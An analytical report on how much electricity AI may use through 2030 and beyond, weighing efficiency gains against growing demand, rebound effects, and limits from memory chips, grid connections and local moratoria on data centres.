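A factory that copies itself still needs steel, copper, chips and power. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, from a series on the online forum LessWrong, estimates how fast an automated economy could grow if the supply of all of these had to grow together. It uses 2017 US government data on what each industry buys from the others, and assumes that robots and computers replace workers and that factories run at emergency levels.

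The calculation estimates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. If all output went into more equipment, an industry that takes two years could double no faster than about every 1.4 years. The slowest essential industry therefore limits the growth of all the rest. If copper mines expand slowly, better robot factories don't help much unless engineers find a way to use less copper.

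Energy imposes a similar limit. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that the essay might be too optimistic about solar-powered factories, because each copy takes energy to make. If, for illustration, a solar panel took a year to generate the energy used to make it, an economy that ran only on such panels could double about every eight months at best. To double every week, it would need panels that generated that energy in ten days. The fastest growth Davidson and MacAskill describe therefore depends on manufacturing methods that nobody has yet.

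Land would not be a serious limit in 2040. A solar farm on a good site produces roughly 80 gigawatt-hours a year per square kilometre, so 26,800 TWh would take about 335,000 square kilometres. That is slightly less than the area of Germany, or 0.2% of the world's land. But if demand kept growing by 50% a year, solar farms would cover all the land on Earth by about 2055.

Vinding's *The future of growth* describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use would grow by 2.3% a year, less than the 2.9% that the United States has averaged over about 350 years. Even at that rate, energy use would rise tenfold every century, and the solar panels needed to supply it would cover all of the Earth's land within a few centuries.

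Waste heat would limit growth in electricity use even if the power were cleaner. Spread over the Earth's surface, the heat from 26,800 TWh a year would be about 0.006 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases and other human influences now add a net 3 watts or so per square metre, about 500 times as much. At 50% growth a year, waste heat would reach that level in the mid-2050s. The limit applies most clearly to nuclear power, since solar panels mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

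Davidson and MacAskill also expect natural resources to limit the explosion eventually, but they disagree with sceptics about how much growth can happen first. Even a few doublings of today's world electricity consumption would be an enormous change.

### Why climate scenarios leave this future out

The IEA includes electricity use by data centres in the main scenarios of its *World Energy Outlook*, because server shipments and construction projects give it fairly good evidence. It leaves out any boost that AI might give to the rest of the economy, because estimates of that boost vary widely and energy use doesn't rise in fixed proportion to economic growth. It also leaves out the energy that AI might save, for similar reasons.

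The IEA examined AI's boost to the economy separately, using estimates in which AI raises world output by 1.3% to 3.8% by 2035. That is roughly one extra year of normal growth, so adding the boost would not have produced a transformative scenario.

Other climate modellers have a practical reason to avoid modelling explosive growth. Most of them use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which date from the 2010s and assume growth rates like those countries have already experienced. Researchers can compare their results because they share these assumptions. A team that assumed the economy would double every few years could not compare its results with the others, and it would have little data for estimating how such an economy would use energy.

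Modellers can defensibly leave this future out if it is very unlikely, but they rarely estimate its probability. The IEA expects world electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. In the extrapolation, AI alone would increase use by about the same amount by 2040.

### Diminishing returns and slow industries

EPRI's projections assume that larger training runs will keep producing better models. By 2030, a single training cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and at some point the improvement might not bring in enough revenue to pay for the next cluster. Growth in training has already slowed, from 6.7-fold a year before 2018 to 4.2-fold since then. EPRI found little evidence in 2025 that models had stopped improving, and progress since then makes a plateau seem even less likely. But even if each generation is better than the last,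 it might not be worth ten times the price.

The argument is harder to make for physical industry, because many machines are already near their physical limits, as Vinding points out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*. Electric motors and pumps are around 90% efficient, and the best solar panels exceed 40%, so no amount of intelligence could make them ten times as efficient. He also argues that people have already made many of the easiest and most useful inventions.

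This is a good objection to the idea that AI will make every machine vastly better. It is weaker against *The industrial explosion*, where growth comes mainly from more machines. If motors can't improve much, an economy with ten times as many of them will need close to ten times the electricity. The limits Vinding describes could therefore slow economic growth while making it more energy-intensive.

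### A transformation that needs little power

AI could also change the economy without using much electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a billion brains use about 175 TWh a year, slightly more than AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Chips work very differently from brains and may never match their efficiency, but the comparison shows that intelligent work doesn't physically require thousands of terawatt-hours.

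Better software could provide some of the progress AI would need to transform the economy. EPRI notes that DeepSeek trained models with about 10% of the computing power that similar American models needed. If AI systems sped up research mostly by finding improvements like that, they could become far more capable on existing computers, and the economy might change faster than anyone could build power plants.

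It is less clear that electricity use would stay low afterwards. Cheaper AI work would be worth using for many more tasks, and chip owners could afford to pay more for power as each chip did more work. A transformation would probably have a small footprint only if people ran out of things they wanted AI to do, or if someone limited how many chips they could use.

### What deliberate slowing would do to demand

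Governments or developers might decide that such rapid change was too dangerous and slow it down. The effect on electricity use would depend on what they restricted. According to Epoch AI, training, experiments and the use of finished models each take about a third of AI's power. A ban on larger training runs would affect training and experiments, but companies could switch the computers to serving customers. EPRI thinks training clusters are unlikely to stand idle.

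Restricting data centres would limit electricity use more directly. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and has since invited applications for only 200 megawatts. But neighbouring Malaysia, which offers incentives to AI data centres, has become one of the main sources of growth in Southeast Asia, so some of the demand may have moved there. For restrictions to work, the United States, China and Europe would probably have to impose them together. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A government that believed it could would have a strong reason to keep building, and to suspect that its rivals were doing the same.

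## Whether efficiency gains will outrun growth in use

AI's electricity use could also fall without any restrictions, if efficiency improved faster than use grew. Lovins calculates AI's electricity use as the number of tasks multiplied by the electricity each one takes. The kind of task matters too, because people keep finding uses for AI that take far more energy than the old ones. As yearly multiples, the three rates combine like this:

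*growth in energy use = growth in number of tasks × shift to heavier tasks ÷ efficiency gain*

Energy use falls only if efficiency improves by a larger factor than the number of tasks multiplied by the computation each one needs. If the number of tasks triples, the average task needs five times as much computation and efficiency improves tenfold, energy use rises by 50%, because 3 × 5 ÷ 10 is 1.5.

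Those numbers roughly fit 2025. AI developers' active users tripled in about a year, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, and the IEA estimates that energy per task falls at least tenfold a year. If all three figures are right, each user must have asked for about five times as much work as a year earlier, through more tasks or heavier ones. This is only a rough check, since the same data centres also train models.

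### How fast energy per task is falling

The best direct measurement comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, one thirty-third as much as a year earlier.

Google's researchers recorded the power that Gemini's machines drew, multiplied it by the time the machines spent on the service, and divided by the number of prompts. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh per prompt, and ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods and overhead such as cooling each added about 0.02 Wh. Counting only the accelerators at Google's most efficient sites, as benchmark studies tend to do, would have given 0.10 Wh.

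Other estimates for an ordinary chat prompt are similar. OpenAI's chief executive has given an average of 0.34 Wh, without explaining the method. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, gives a median of 0.31 Wh.

A median is a poor measure of total energy use, though. If 95% of prompts took 0.24 Wh and the other 5% took 24 Wh, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 1.43 Wh, about six times as much. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very energy-intensive prompts distort the average, but those prompts still add to the total. Their figure also leaves out training, images, video and users' own devices. Google did not publish the number of prompts, so nobody outside the company can work out the total.

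The thirty-threefold fall doesn't quite compare like with like either. Google ranks its models by energy per prompt and reports the figure for the model that handles the median prompt. Moving ordinary questions to a smaller model therefore lowers the reported figure, even if no model has become more efficient. That is a real energy saving if the answers are good enough, but a company can't repeat it every year.

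Google's emissions figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is market-based. It would be about 0.09 grams with the location-based carbon intensity of 345 g/kWh that Google reported for 2024.

### Where the gains come from

Software accounts for most of the recent improvement in efficiency. At Google, better models cut energy per prompt by a factor of 23, and keeping machines busier cut it by a further factor of 1.4.

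Several techniques can make a model more efficient to run. Developers can divide it into many parts and use only a few of them for each word, a design called mixture of experts. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or store a model's numbers with fewer digits. The company running the model can process many users' prompts together, so the chips fetch the model from memory once for the whole group. It can also have a small model draft several words at a time and have the large model check them.

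The IEA cites research in which the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Leading AI chips have improved more slowly, by 30% to 40% a year, and the gains are shrinking as transistors get harder to improve. Moving data between chips and memory takes a growing share of the energy. Manufacturers hope to reduce this energy use by stacking memory on top of processors and replacing electrical links with optical ones.

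Together, the software trend and a 35% hardware gain raise efficiency about 3.8-fold a year, cutting energy per task by 74%. That is almost exactly the rate Lovins expected, and well short of tenfold. Over five years, 3.8-fold yearly gains would make AI about 800 times as efficient, compared with 100,000 times for tenfold gains. The slower rate seems better for long forecasts because the tenfold figure covers a few years in which companies made many easy improvements for the first time.

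Software improvements can also reach existing servers within days. Better chips save energy only as companies replace old servers, which takes years.

### How much more energy the new tasks take

The IEA estimates that replacing all web searches with AI queries would use less than 4 TWh of electricity a year. This assumes 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each, several times what a typical text prompt uses. Companies are seeking tens of gigawatts, far more than these queries would need, so most of it must be for other purposes. The IEA notes that none of the companies that publish their energy use per prompt has said how it will divide its planned capacity between training, video, agents and other work.

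*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy AI tasks use and adjusts them to cover the same equipment. The last column gives each task's energy use as a multiple of that of a short chat answer.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
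| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |
| A day's work with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 6,300 |

If one chat prompt in 440 became an agent task, total energy use would double. A billion people who each asked for twenty chat answers and three reasoning answers a day would use 7.7 TWh a year. If they replaced the three reasoning answers with ten agent tasks, they would use 550 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

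The figure of 150 Wh rests on very little evidence. It comes from *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, 2026), in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, a coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. About 96% of those tokens were the agent rereading its earlier work. Rereading takes less energy than processing new text, but no developer has published how much less. Hausfather assumed, based on prices, that it takes a tenth as much, and estimated a total of 170 kilowatt-hours, with a full range of 70 to 330.

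He is also a heavy user. His median session took about 600 Wh, while another programmer estimated 41 Wh for his own.

Measurements on real hardware suggest the order of magnitude is right. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured an average draw of 1,406 watts for a computer running a coding agent, so a task of about six and a half minutes would use 150 Wh. Readings from the graphics chips alone missed about 44% of the energy. The agent had the machine to itself, while commercial services share each machine among many users, which lowers the energy per task. But commercial models are also often larger, which raises it.

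### Why electricity use levelled off after 2010, and why it rose again

Between 2010 and 2018, efficiency gains almost kept up with growth in demand. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020), which summarises a study by Koomey, Eric Masanet and others, reports that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018. Over that period, computing grew by about 26% a year, while the energy needed for each unit of computing fell by about 20% a year.

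Much of that gain came from virtualisation, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, which let companies fill servers that had been mostly idle. The number of servers rose by only 30%, and each used less energy for the same computing. Storage became almost ten times as efficient, and companies moved their work from small server rooms to large data centres with less overhead.

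A company can make some of these savings only once. It can't fill servers that are already full, and PUE can't fall below 1.0. Masanet and colleagues warned in 2020 that the remaining potential could hold electricity use steady for one more doubling of computing. At the earlier growth rate, computing would have doubled in three years.

In the United States, the plateau had ended years before chatbots became popular. Data centres there used around 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 and 76 TWh in 2018, according to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*. Their use then grew by 18% a year to 176 TWh in 2023. Berkeley Lab attributes the growth since 2017 largely to AI servers, which hold several accelerators and draw far more power than ordinary servers.

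The trend in US data-centre electricity use has twice changed after Berkeley Lab researchers reported on it, according to slides on the Environmental Law Institute's website. Their 2007 report followed a doubling in five years and said use could double again by 2011, but it stayed nearly flat. Their 2016 report said use could remain flat until 2020, but it grew.

AI is becoming more efficient much faster than computing did in the 2010s, when efficiency rose about 1.25-fold a year. But demand for AI is growing even faster, so electricity use is still rising. For electricity use to level off again, demand would probably have to grow more slowly.

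### What happens when AI is added to a climate model

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, tested this competition for the United States up to 2050. They added an AI industry to GCAM, an integrated assessment model that climate researchers often use. The industry produces calculations and consumes electricity:

*E = S × γ*

E is electricity use, S is the number of calculations, and γ is the electricity each calculation takes, including cooling and other overhead. GCAM works out S from economic growth, prices and assumptions about how strongly customers respond to both.

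The baseline holds γ constant, so efficiency never improves. AI then uses about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of US electricity. Kim and colleagues compare this with two paths on which efficiency improves:

- On the slow path, chips improve by about 180% a decade, or 11% a year. Electricity use is lower than in the baseline, but rising incomes eventually push it up.
- On the rapid path, performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035. Electricity use falls so low that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test.

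Efficiency improves no faster on the rapid path than it has recently in AI chips, so the problem probably lies in the baseline. If efficiency stays fixed, electricity use can double between 2030 and 2050 only if the number of calculations also doubles, which is growth of just 3.5% a year. Kim and colleagues scaled the model to match observed electricity use and compared its baseline with other forecasts, most of which already include efficiency gains. Applying the gains again seems to count them twice. The baseline is therefore more useful as a reference point than as a forecast.

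It is also low for 2030. In Berkeley Lab's latest forecast, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect all US data centres to use 649 TWh that year, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Their result is sensitive to assumptions about the servers that answer users' requests. Raising both the average utilisation and the idle power from 20% to 30% brings the total to 782 TWh.

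Kim and colleagues' main finding is that electricity use depends much more on how demand for AI computing responds to income than on how it responds to price. They vary the income elasticity, the percentage rise in demand when incomes rise by 1%, from 1.6 to 3.5. At 3.5, mid-century electricity use is about 150% above the baseline, or nearly 2,100 TWh. Varying the price elasticity, the percentage change in demand when prices rise by 1%, from −0.2 to −1.2 changes electricity use by no more than 5%.

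So a modest tax on electricity would probably do little to restrain AI, because electricity is only about 8% of the cost of running an accelerator. But the price test used the baseline, where efficiency was constant, so it doesn't show what customers would do if better software made AI ten times cheaper. The high income result also depends on an elasticity well above the 1.6 to 2.0 that Kim and colleagues take from comparable services.

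The point about timing is more robust. Rapid efficiency gains that soon run out can leave electricity use higher in 2050 than slower gains that continue. The date when growth in demand overtakes efficiency gains can shift by decades.

### Two other estimates of what efficiency can save

In the IEA's High Efficiency Case, developers match model size to the task, keep improving their models and perhaps run more AI on users' own devices. Data centres use 8% less electricity than in the Base Case in 2030 and 15% less in 2035, but their 2035 use is still more than twice that of 2025.

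The savings look small beside a tenfold yearly gain, partly because the Base Case already includes large improvements. The IEA also bases its forecast on server shipments, so more efficient models lower the projected electricity use only if companies buy fewer servers or leave them idle instead of filling the spare time with other work. Some of the saving may also be electricity use that has moved to phones and laptops, which data-centre figures don't include.

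Turkay, Pehlivan and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint*. They estimate the computing needed to train AI from the size and number of models, and the computing needed to run it from population, adoption and the computing each query takes. They then divide the total by efficiency to get electricity use. In their baseline, AI takes 23% of the world's electricity by 2050. The share is 42% if developers build many small models and 11% if they build fewer, larger ones.

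Those percentages deserve little confidence. The abstract gives AI a share of up to 30% under current trends, but describes a roughly tenfold rise in its electricity use. AI's share starts at 0.4% in 2024, so if world consumption doubled by 2050, a 23% share would mean AI's use had grown more than a hundredfold.

In the model by Turkay and colleagues, demand must also eventually outgrow efficiency gains, because the gains slow over time while AI models and queries keep growing. They justify the slowdown by the physical limits of chips, which is reasonable for hardware but less certain for software.

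Their preference for fewer, larger models seems to conflict with the IEA's advice to use smaller ones. The disagreement is mostly about training. In their scenarios, training causes up to 68.5% of emissions, and having fewer models means much less training. The IEA says the balance of AI's energy use has already shifted decisively from training to inference. If so, using small models for simple tasks should save more energy than reducing the number of models.

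Emissions in the many-small-models scenario reach 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2050 if countries keep their present electricity mixes, and 12.8 billion if they meet their renewable targets. In the fewer-large-models scenario, they reach 6.6 and 4.9 billion tonnes respectively. Turkay and colleagues conclude that efficiency alone cuts emissions by less than 20%, compared with up to 40% when developers consolidate models and the grid gets cleaner.

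### The rebound effect

All these scenarios treat efficiency and demand as mostly separate, but greater efficiency makes AI cheaper, so people use it more. The rebound effect is the part of an efficiency gain that this extra use cancels out. When the extra use more than cancels out the gain, economists call it backfire or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

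Whether AI backfires depends on its price elasticity, written here without the minus sign. If the price falls in proportion to the energy each task takes, then:

*change in energy use = efficiency gain to the power of (elasticity − 1)*

For a tenfold efficiency gain, the results are:

| Price elasticity | Growth in use | Change in energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 68% lower |
| 1.0 | 10-fold | None |
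| 1.2 | 16-fold | 58% higher |

Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI computing directly. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013 and a more recent one of about 0.5 for cloud computing, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In a simulation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), halving the price of tokens more than doubles their use, but this result depends on the designers' assumptions about how customers behave.

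Meta's experience offers some evidence of rebound. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites researchers at the company who found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses. Hausfather points out that AI chips do about 150 times as many calculations per unit of energy as they did in 2016, and argues that if such gains were going to reduce AI's energy use, they would have done so by now.

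That doesn't prove backfire, because AI also became far more capable over those years, and people would have used it more even at a constant price. Without efficiency gains, the same amount of AI would have taken much more electricity, though people would probably have bought less of it. The 2010s are a counterexample, since computing became much cheaper but its electricity use barely rose.

Some efficiency gains are likely to increase use more than others because they lower costs more. Halving an accelerator's power use would lower its total cost by only about 4%, so better cooling or more energy-efficient chips should lead to little extra use. Software that needs half as many chip-hours nearly halves the total cost. Software gains, which are also the fastest, are therefore the most likely to increase use. Cheaper AI could also raise energy use by making the whole economy grow.

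### What efficiency does in each future

If AI proves a bubble, efficiency gains will have less growth in use to offset, and they could help to cause the crash. If better software lets each server do several times as much work, the servers already installed may be enough for every paying customer, and companies will find it hard to recover the cost of new ones. Electricity use would then fall only slowly, as in any crash, because low prices would attract new users.

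The lasting-technology future is the hardest to predict. In the IEA's Base Case, electricity use at AI-focused data centres grows by about 25% a year until 2030. If efficiency also improved 3.8-fold a year, those data centres would do nearly 2,500 times as much AI work in 2030 as in 2025. That could happen if every chat answer became an agent task and the number of tasks rose about sixfold, but it is hard to reconcile with the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Either efficiency gains will slow, or an ordinary technology will need less electricity than the Base Case projects. If the software gains ran out, leaving only the 35% annual hardware gain, electricity use would rise whenever demand for AI work grew faster than that.

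If AI proves transformative, chips would be so profitable that their owners would run as many as they could get. Electricity use would then depend mainly on how many chips manufacturers could make and how many the grid could power, while efficiency would mostly determine how much work AI did with that electricity.

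## Whether chips, grids and local opposition will limit growth

Chip production and grid capacity may already limit AI's electricity use. If they do, the lasting-technology and transformative futures would have almost the same footprint until about 2030, because in both, the world would run as many servers as it could build and connect. The IEA's Lift-Off Case is only 7% above its Base Case in 2030, but 37% above it in 2035.

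### What extra demand does when supply is fixed

When a product is scarce, extra demand first raises its price and lengthens the queue for it. Sales rise only after someone builds another factory or power line. Memory chip prices, for example, rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, according to the IEA, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

A backlog of orders can also hide falling demand. If companies wanted 40 GW of new servers a year and manufacturers could make only 25 GW, demand could drop by more than a third before shipments fell. Strong growth in electricity use until 2030 would therefore be weak evidence of demand for AI after that.

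Supply isn't completely fixed, because owners can run their servers harder or retire them later. The Base Case implies about 225 GW of installed data-centre capacity in 2030, drawing 48% of its maximum on average. Raising that average by three percentage points would add about 60 TWh, nearly all of the 63 TWh difference between the Base and Lift-Off cases.

### How long the equipment takes to arrive

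The waiting times below are the IEA's estimates from April 2026, except the construction time, which comes from Lovins. The last column shows when a developer who started in December 2026 would be ready.

| What the developer needs | Typical wait | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building | 1.5–2.5 years | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply | 2–3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
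| Gas turbines, which drive generators | About 5 years | Late 2031 |
| Grid connection, in many places | Up to 5–10 years | As late as 2031–2036 |

These waits overlap, so a project takes as long as its slowest part. Faster delivery of transformers would not help a site open sooner if it has to wait six years for a grid connection. In places with long queues, most data centres that will be running in 2030 have already applied to connect.

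Shortages seem to have eased little, if at all, during 2026. In the first half of the year, data center capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 GW, and vacancy fell to 1.4% despite record construction, according to figures from the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). That left about 150 MW empty, less than one large AI site needs. In July, Patrizio (2026) reported that as much as half of the capacity due that year could be late. Microsoft's suppliers were still behind schedule in October.

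### Memory and the number of AI servers

Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, chips that supply them with data very quickly. The leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes up three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The IEA cites analysts who think present production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. New chip factories take so long to open that the shortage could last at least until the end of 2027.

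The memory limit would allow faster growth than the IEA projects in its Base Case. At 60% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, 25 GW of servers would use about 158 TWh a year. If manufacturers shipped that much in both 2026 and 2027, and owners retired no old servers, electricity use at AI-focused data centres would rise from 150 TWh a year to about 465 TWh by the end of 2027. The Base Case doesn't reach that level until 2030, so memory alone can't explain its slower growth. The wait for power probably matters more.

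The limit is more of a problem for the highest forecasts. Two years at the limit would take the world's AI data centres from about 30 GW to roughly 80 GW by the end of 2027. Ostrovsky's trend for the United States implies about 200 GW worldwide by the end of the decade, if half the total is American. To reach that, manufacturers would have to supply about 40 GW a year from 2028 to 2030, which they could do only if they had already started building many of the factories.

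Chip production also depends on helium, which cools manufacturing equipment and keeps it free of contamination. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until war damaged its plants in early 2026, and Taiwan and South Korea had bought more than half of theirs from the Gulf. Chipmakers drew on their stocks and turned to other suppliers. Nvidia's revenue still doubled in the year to November, so the shortage can't have hurt its sales much. But revenue can also rise because of higher prices, so those figures don't show how many more accelerators it shipped.

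### Which grids come under strain first

A world total can't show whether a particular grid has room for more data centers. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates where Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple will need electricity in 2030. The researchers used language models to extract siting plans from company reports, policy documents and news coverage, then projected each company's electricity use under three rates of expansion.

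The six companies' combined electricity demand is projected to rise from about 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030. Fewer than ten regions account for nearly two-thirds of the demand. Chen and colleagues measure the strain on each region's grid by dividing data centres' demand there by the region's generating capacity. They treat a result above 0.25 as a sign that the region may need new transmission lines or extra power plants for peak hours.

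| Region | Stress index in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Ireland | Nearly 0.5 |
| Oregon | Above 0.25 |
| Virginia, Nebraska, Washington | 0.20–0.30 |
| Texas, Japan, Australia | Below 0.10 |

Ireland's place at the top is plausible, but the figure looks high. The six companies would use more than 15 TWh there, over twice what all Irish data centres used in 2024.

The index does not capture the problems Texas has had connecting new customers to its grid. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, praise the state's connection process as efficient. Four months after their study appeared, the governor halted the process. Requests had by then reached an estimated 474 GW (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), though many probably came from developers outside the six companies. A region with plenty of power plants can still lack the power lines to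 connect new customers or the engineers to study their applications.

### Why China's limit is different

American companies can buy the best accelerators but struggle to find power for them. Chinese companies can get the power but not enough advanced accelerators. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, under rules that have varied in strictness, and Chinese manufacturers have not been able to make up the shortfall.

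Power is much less of a constraint in China, which uses around 10,000 TWh of electricity a year. Data centres account for just over 1% of that, compared with more than 5% in the United States. China's total consumption has recently grown by about 500 TWh a year, slightly more than all the world's data centres use. American data centres added 41 TWh of demand in 2025. If Chinese accelerators needed twice as much electricity as American ones for the same work, matching that expansion would take 82 TWh, about a sixth of China's usual annual growth.

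The IEA reports that China has registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators each. If each had exactly 10,000, and each accelerator used 2 kilowatts, the clusters would together draw about 0.8 GW, less than some single sites that American companies are building. Their actual draw is higher, since some must be well above the minimum size.

More chips would therefore raise electricity use quickly in China, while in the United States they might sit in warehouses until a grid connection is available. The two countries also depend on each other's supplies. Electrical transformers and power electronics rely on materials and parts from a few producers, notably in China, and trade restrictions have already affected some of these supplies.

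### How much local opposition has stopped

American residents object to data centres because of electricity bills, water, noise and land use. Several organisations count the projects that residents have stopped, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delays as well as cancellations, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the same tracker's figures for the second quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a narrower count by the firm Relae. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on public records and a survey of officials.

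| Count | Period | Projects | Value | Includes delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | Yes |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Yes |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Yes |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | No |
| Heatmap News | July–September 2026 | – | About $130 billion | No |

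Heatmap News put the value of cancelled projects at twice Relae's figure for the same three months. Even the higher figure may be too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Relae counted 16 cancellations, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

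Heatmap News counts $260 billion of projects stopped by opponents in the first nine months of 2026. At $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, that is 5 to 6.5 GW, or at least half a year's growth, since the IEA expects American capacity to grow by about 10 GW a year until 2030. If the announced budgets leave out the computers, the lost capacity could be twice as large. But some developers will build elsewhere, and others had probably proposed more sites than they meant to use.

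### The new rules of 2026

In July, New York became the first state to pause large data centres. The order suspends environmental permits for new sites of 50 megawatts or more (ECOS, *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers*) and lasts a year (Inside Climate News, *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause*). Maine had come within one House vote of a statewide ban earlier in the year.

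Texas followed in August, when Governor Abbott ordered officials to check every data centre in the connection process before any could proceed (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). About 300 large projects could face delays, but many others fall outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). In early October, Heatmap News still described Texas projects as stalled.

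By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In California, local governments have passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June (Ortiz 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*). By the day after the November elections, Americans had voted on 47 local measures during the year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium a week later, although no developer had applied to build a very large data centre there.

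State legislators have also become less eager to attract data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that bills to create or increase incentives fell from 32% of data-centre bills in Bernard's 2025 review to 11% in the 2026 sessions.

Most of the pauses are short. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists moratoria of six months in Harpersville, Alabama, and 18 months in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, though one in Independence County, Arkansas, runs through 2031. A one-year pause on building permits may not delay a project if the site has to wait five years for power anyway. The Texas order could delay projects more, because it holds up grid connections.

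### Whether the limits will loosen after 2030

Equipment shortages may well end, because high prices give manufacturers a reason to build factories. Memory plants started in 2026 should open around 2028, and buyers who joined the 2025 rush for gas turbines should receive them around 2030. Grid connections requested during the boom should start to arrive in large numbers in the early 2030s.

Some developers hope to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity from gas. The IEA estimates that between 15 and 27 GW of on-site gas plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but satellite images indicate that only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building. AI servers' power use swings quickly, and generators break down, so a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. With 50% extra capacity,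 those plants could supply 10 to 18 GW of data centres, or 9% to 16% of the growth in world capacity in the Base Case. Many of these developers will also have to wait for turbines.

Flexible connections look more promising because they use existing equipment. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest. If a data centre agrees to cut its use in those hours, the operator may be able to connect it before reinforcing the grid. A one-gigawatt site that halved its draw for 100 hours a year would give up 50 gigawatt-hours, less than 1% of what it could use, which would be a small loss if it let the site open a year early.

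Owners could delay training runs during those hours, or switch to batteries so that customers would not notice. Data centres may have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030, according to the IEA. But a flexible connection still needs a power line to the site, and it works less well where electricity is short for weeks at a time.

The IEA therefore sees more room for high growth after 2030. This argument is weakest on local opposition, because the higher prices that bring more memory factories don't make residents want a data centre. More construction could also lead to more bans. Turbine makers and utilities may hold back from expanding if they fear a crash.

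### How to tell whether demand or supply sets the pace

Supply appears to be limiting the market in late 2026, since few data centres are empty and deliveries are late. If demand became the limit instead, memory prices and accelerator rents would fall while shipments were still growing. Developers would give up places in grid queues, and owners would struggle to rent out older accelerators that the shortage had kept in use.

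Low vacancy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can lease a building before it has customers for the computers inside. The utilisation of accelerators would be better evidence, but few owners publish it. The Texas audit could provide another test. If most of the projects can show they have land, money and customers, the queue for power is real, but many withdrawals would mean that much of the apparent demand was speculative.

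## Where the electricity will come from and how much carbon it will carry

A developer facing a five-year wait for a grid connection has a strong reason to take whatever power is available sooner, even if it comes from burning gas. Any forecast of AI's emissions therefore depends on guesses about power plants as well as servers.

### The power mix in the IEA's projections

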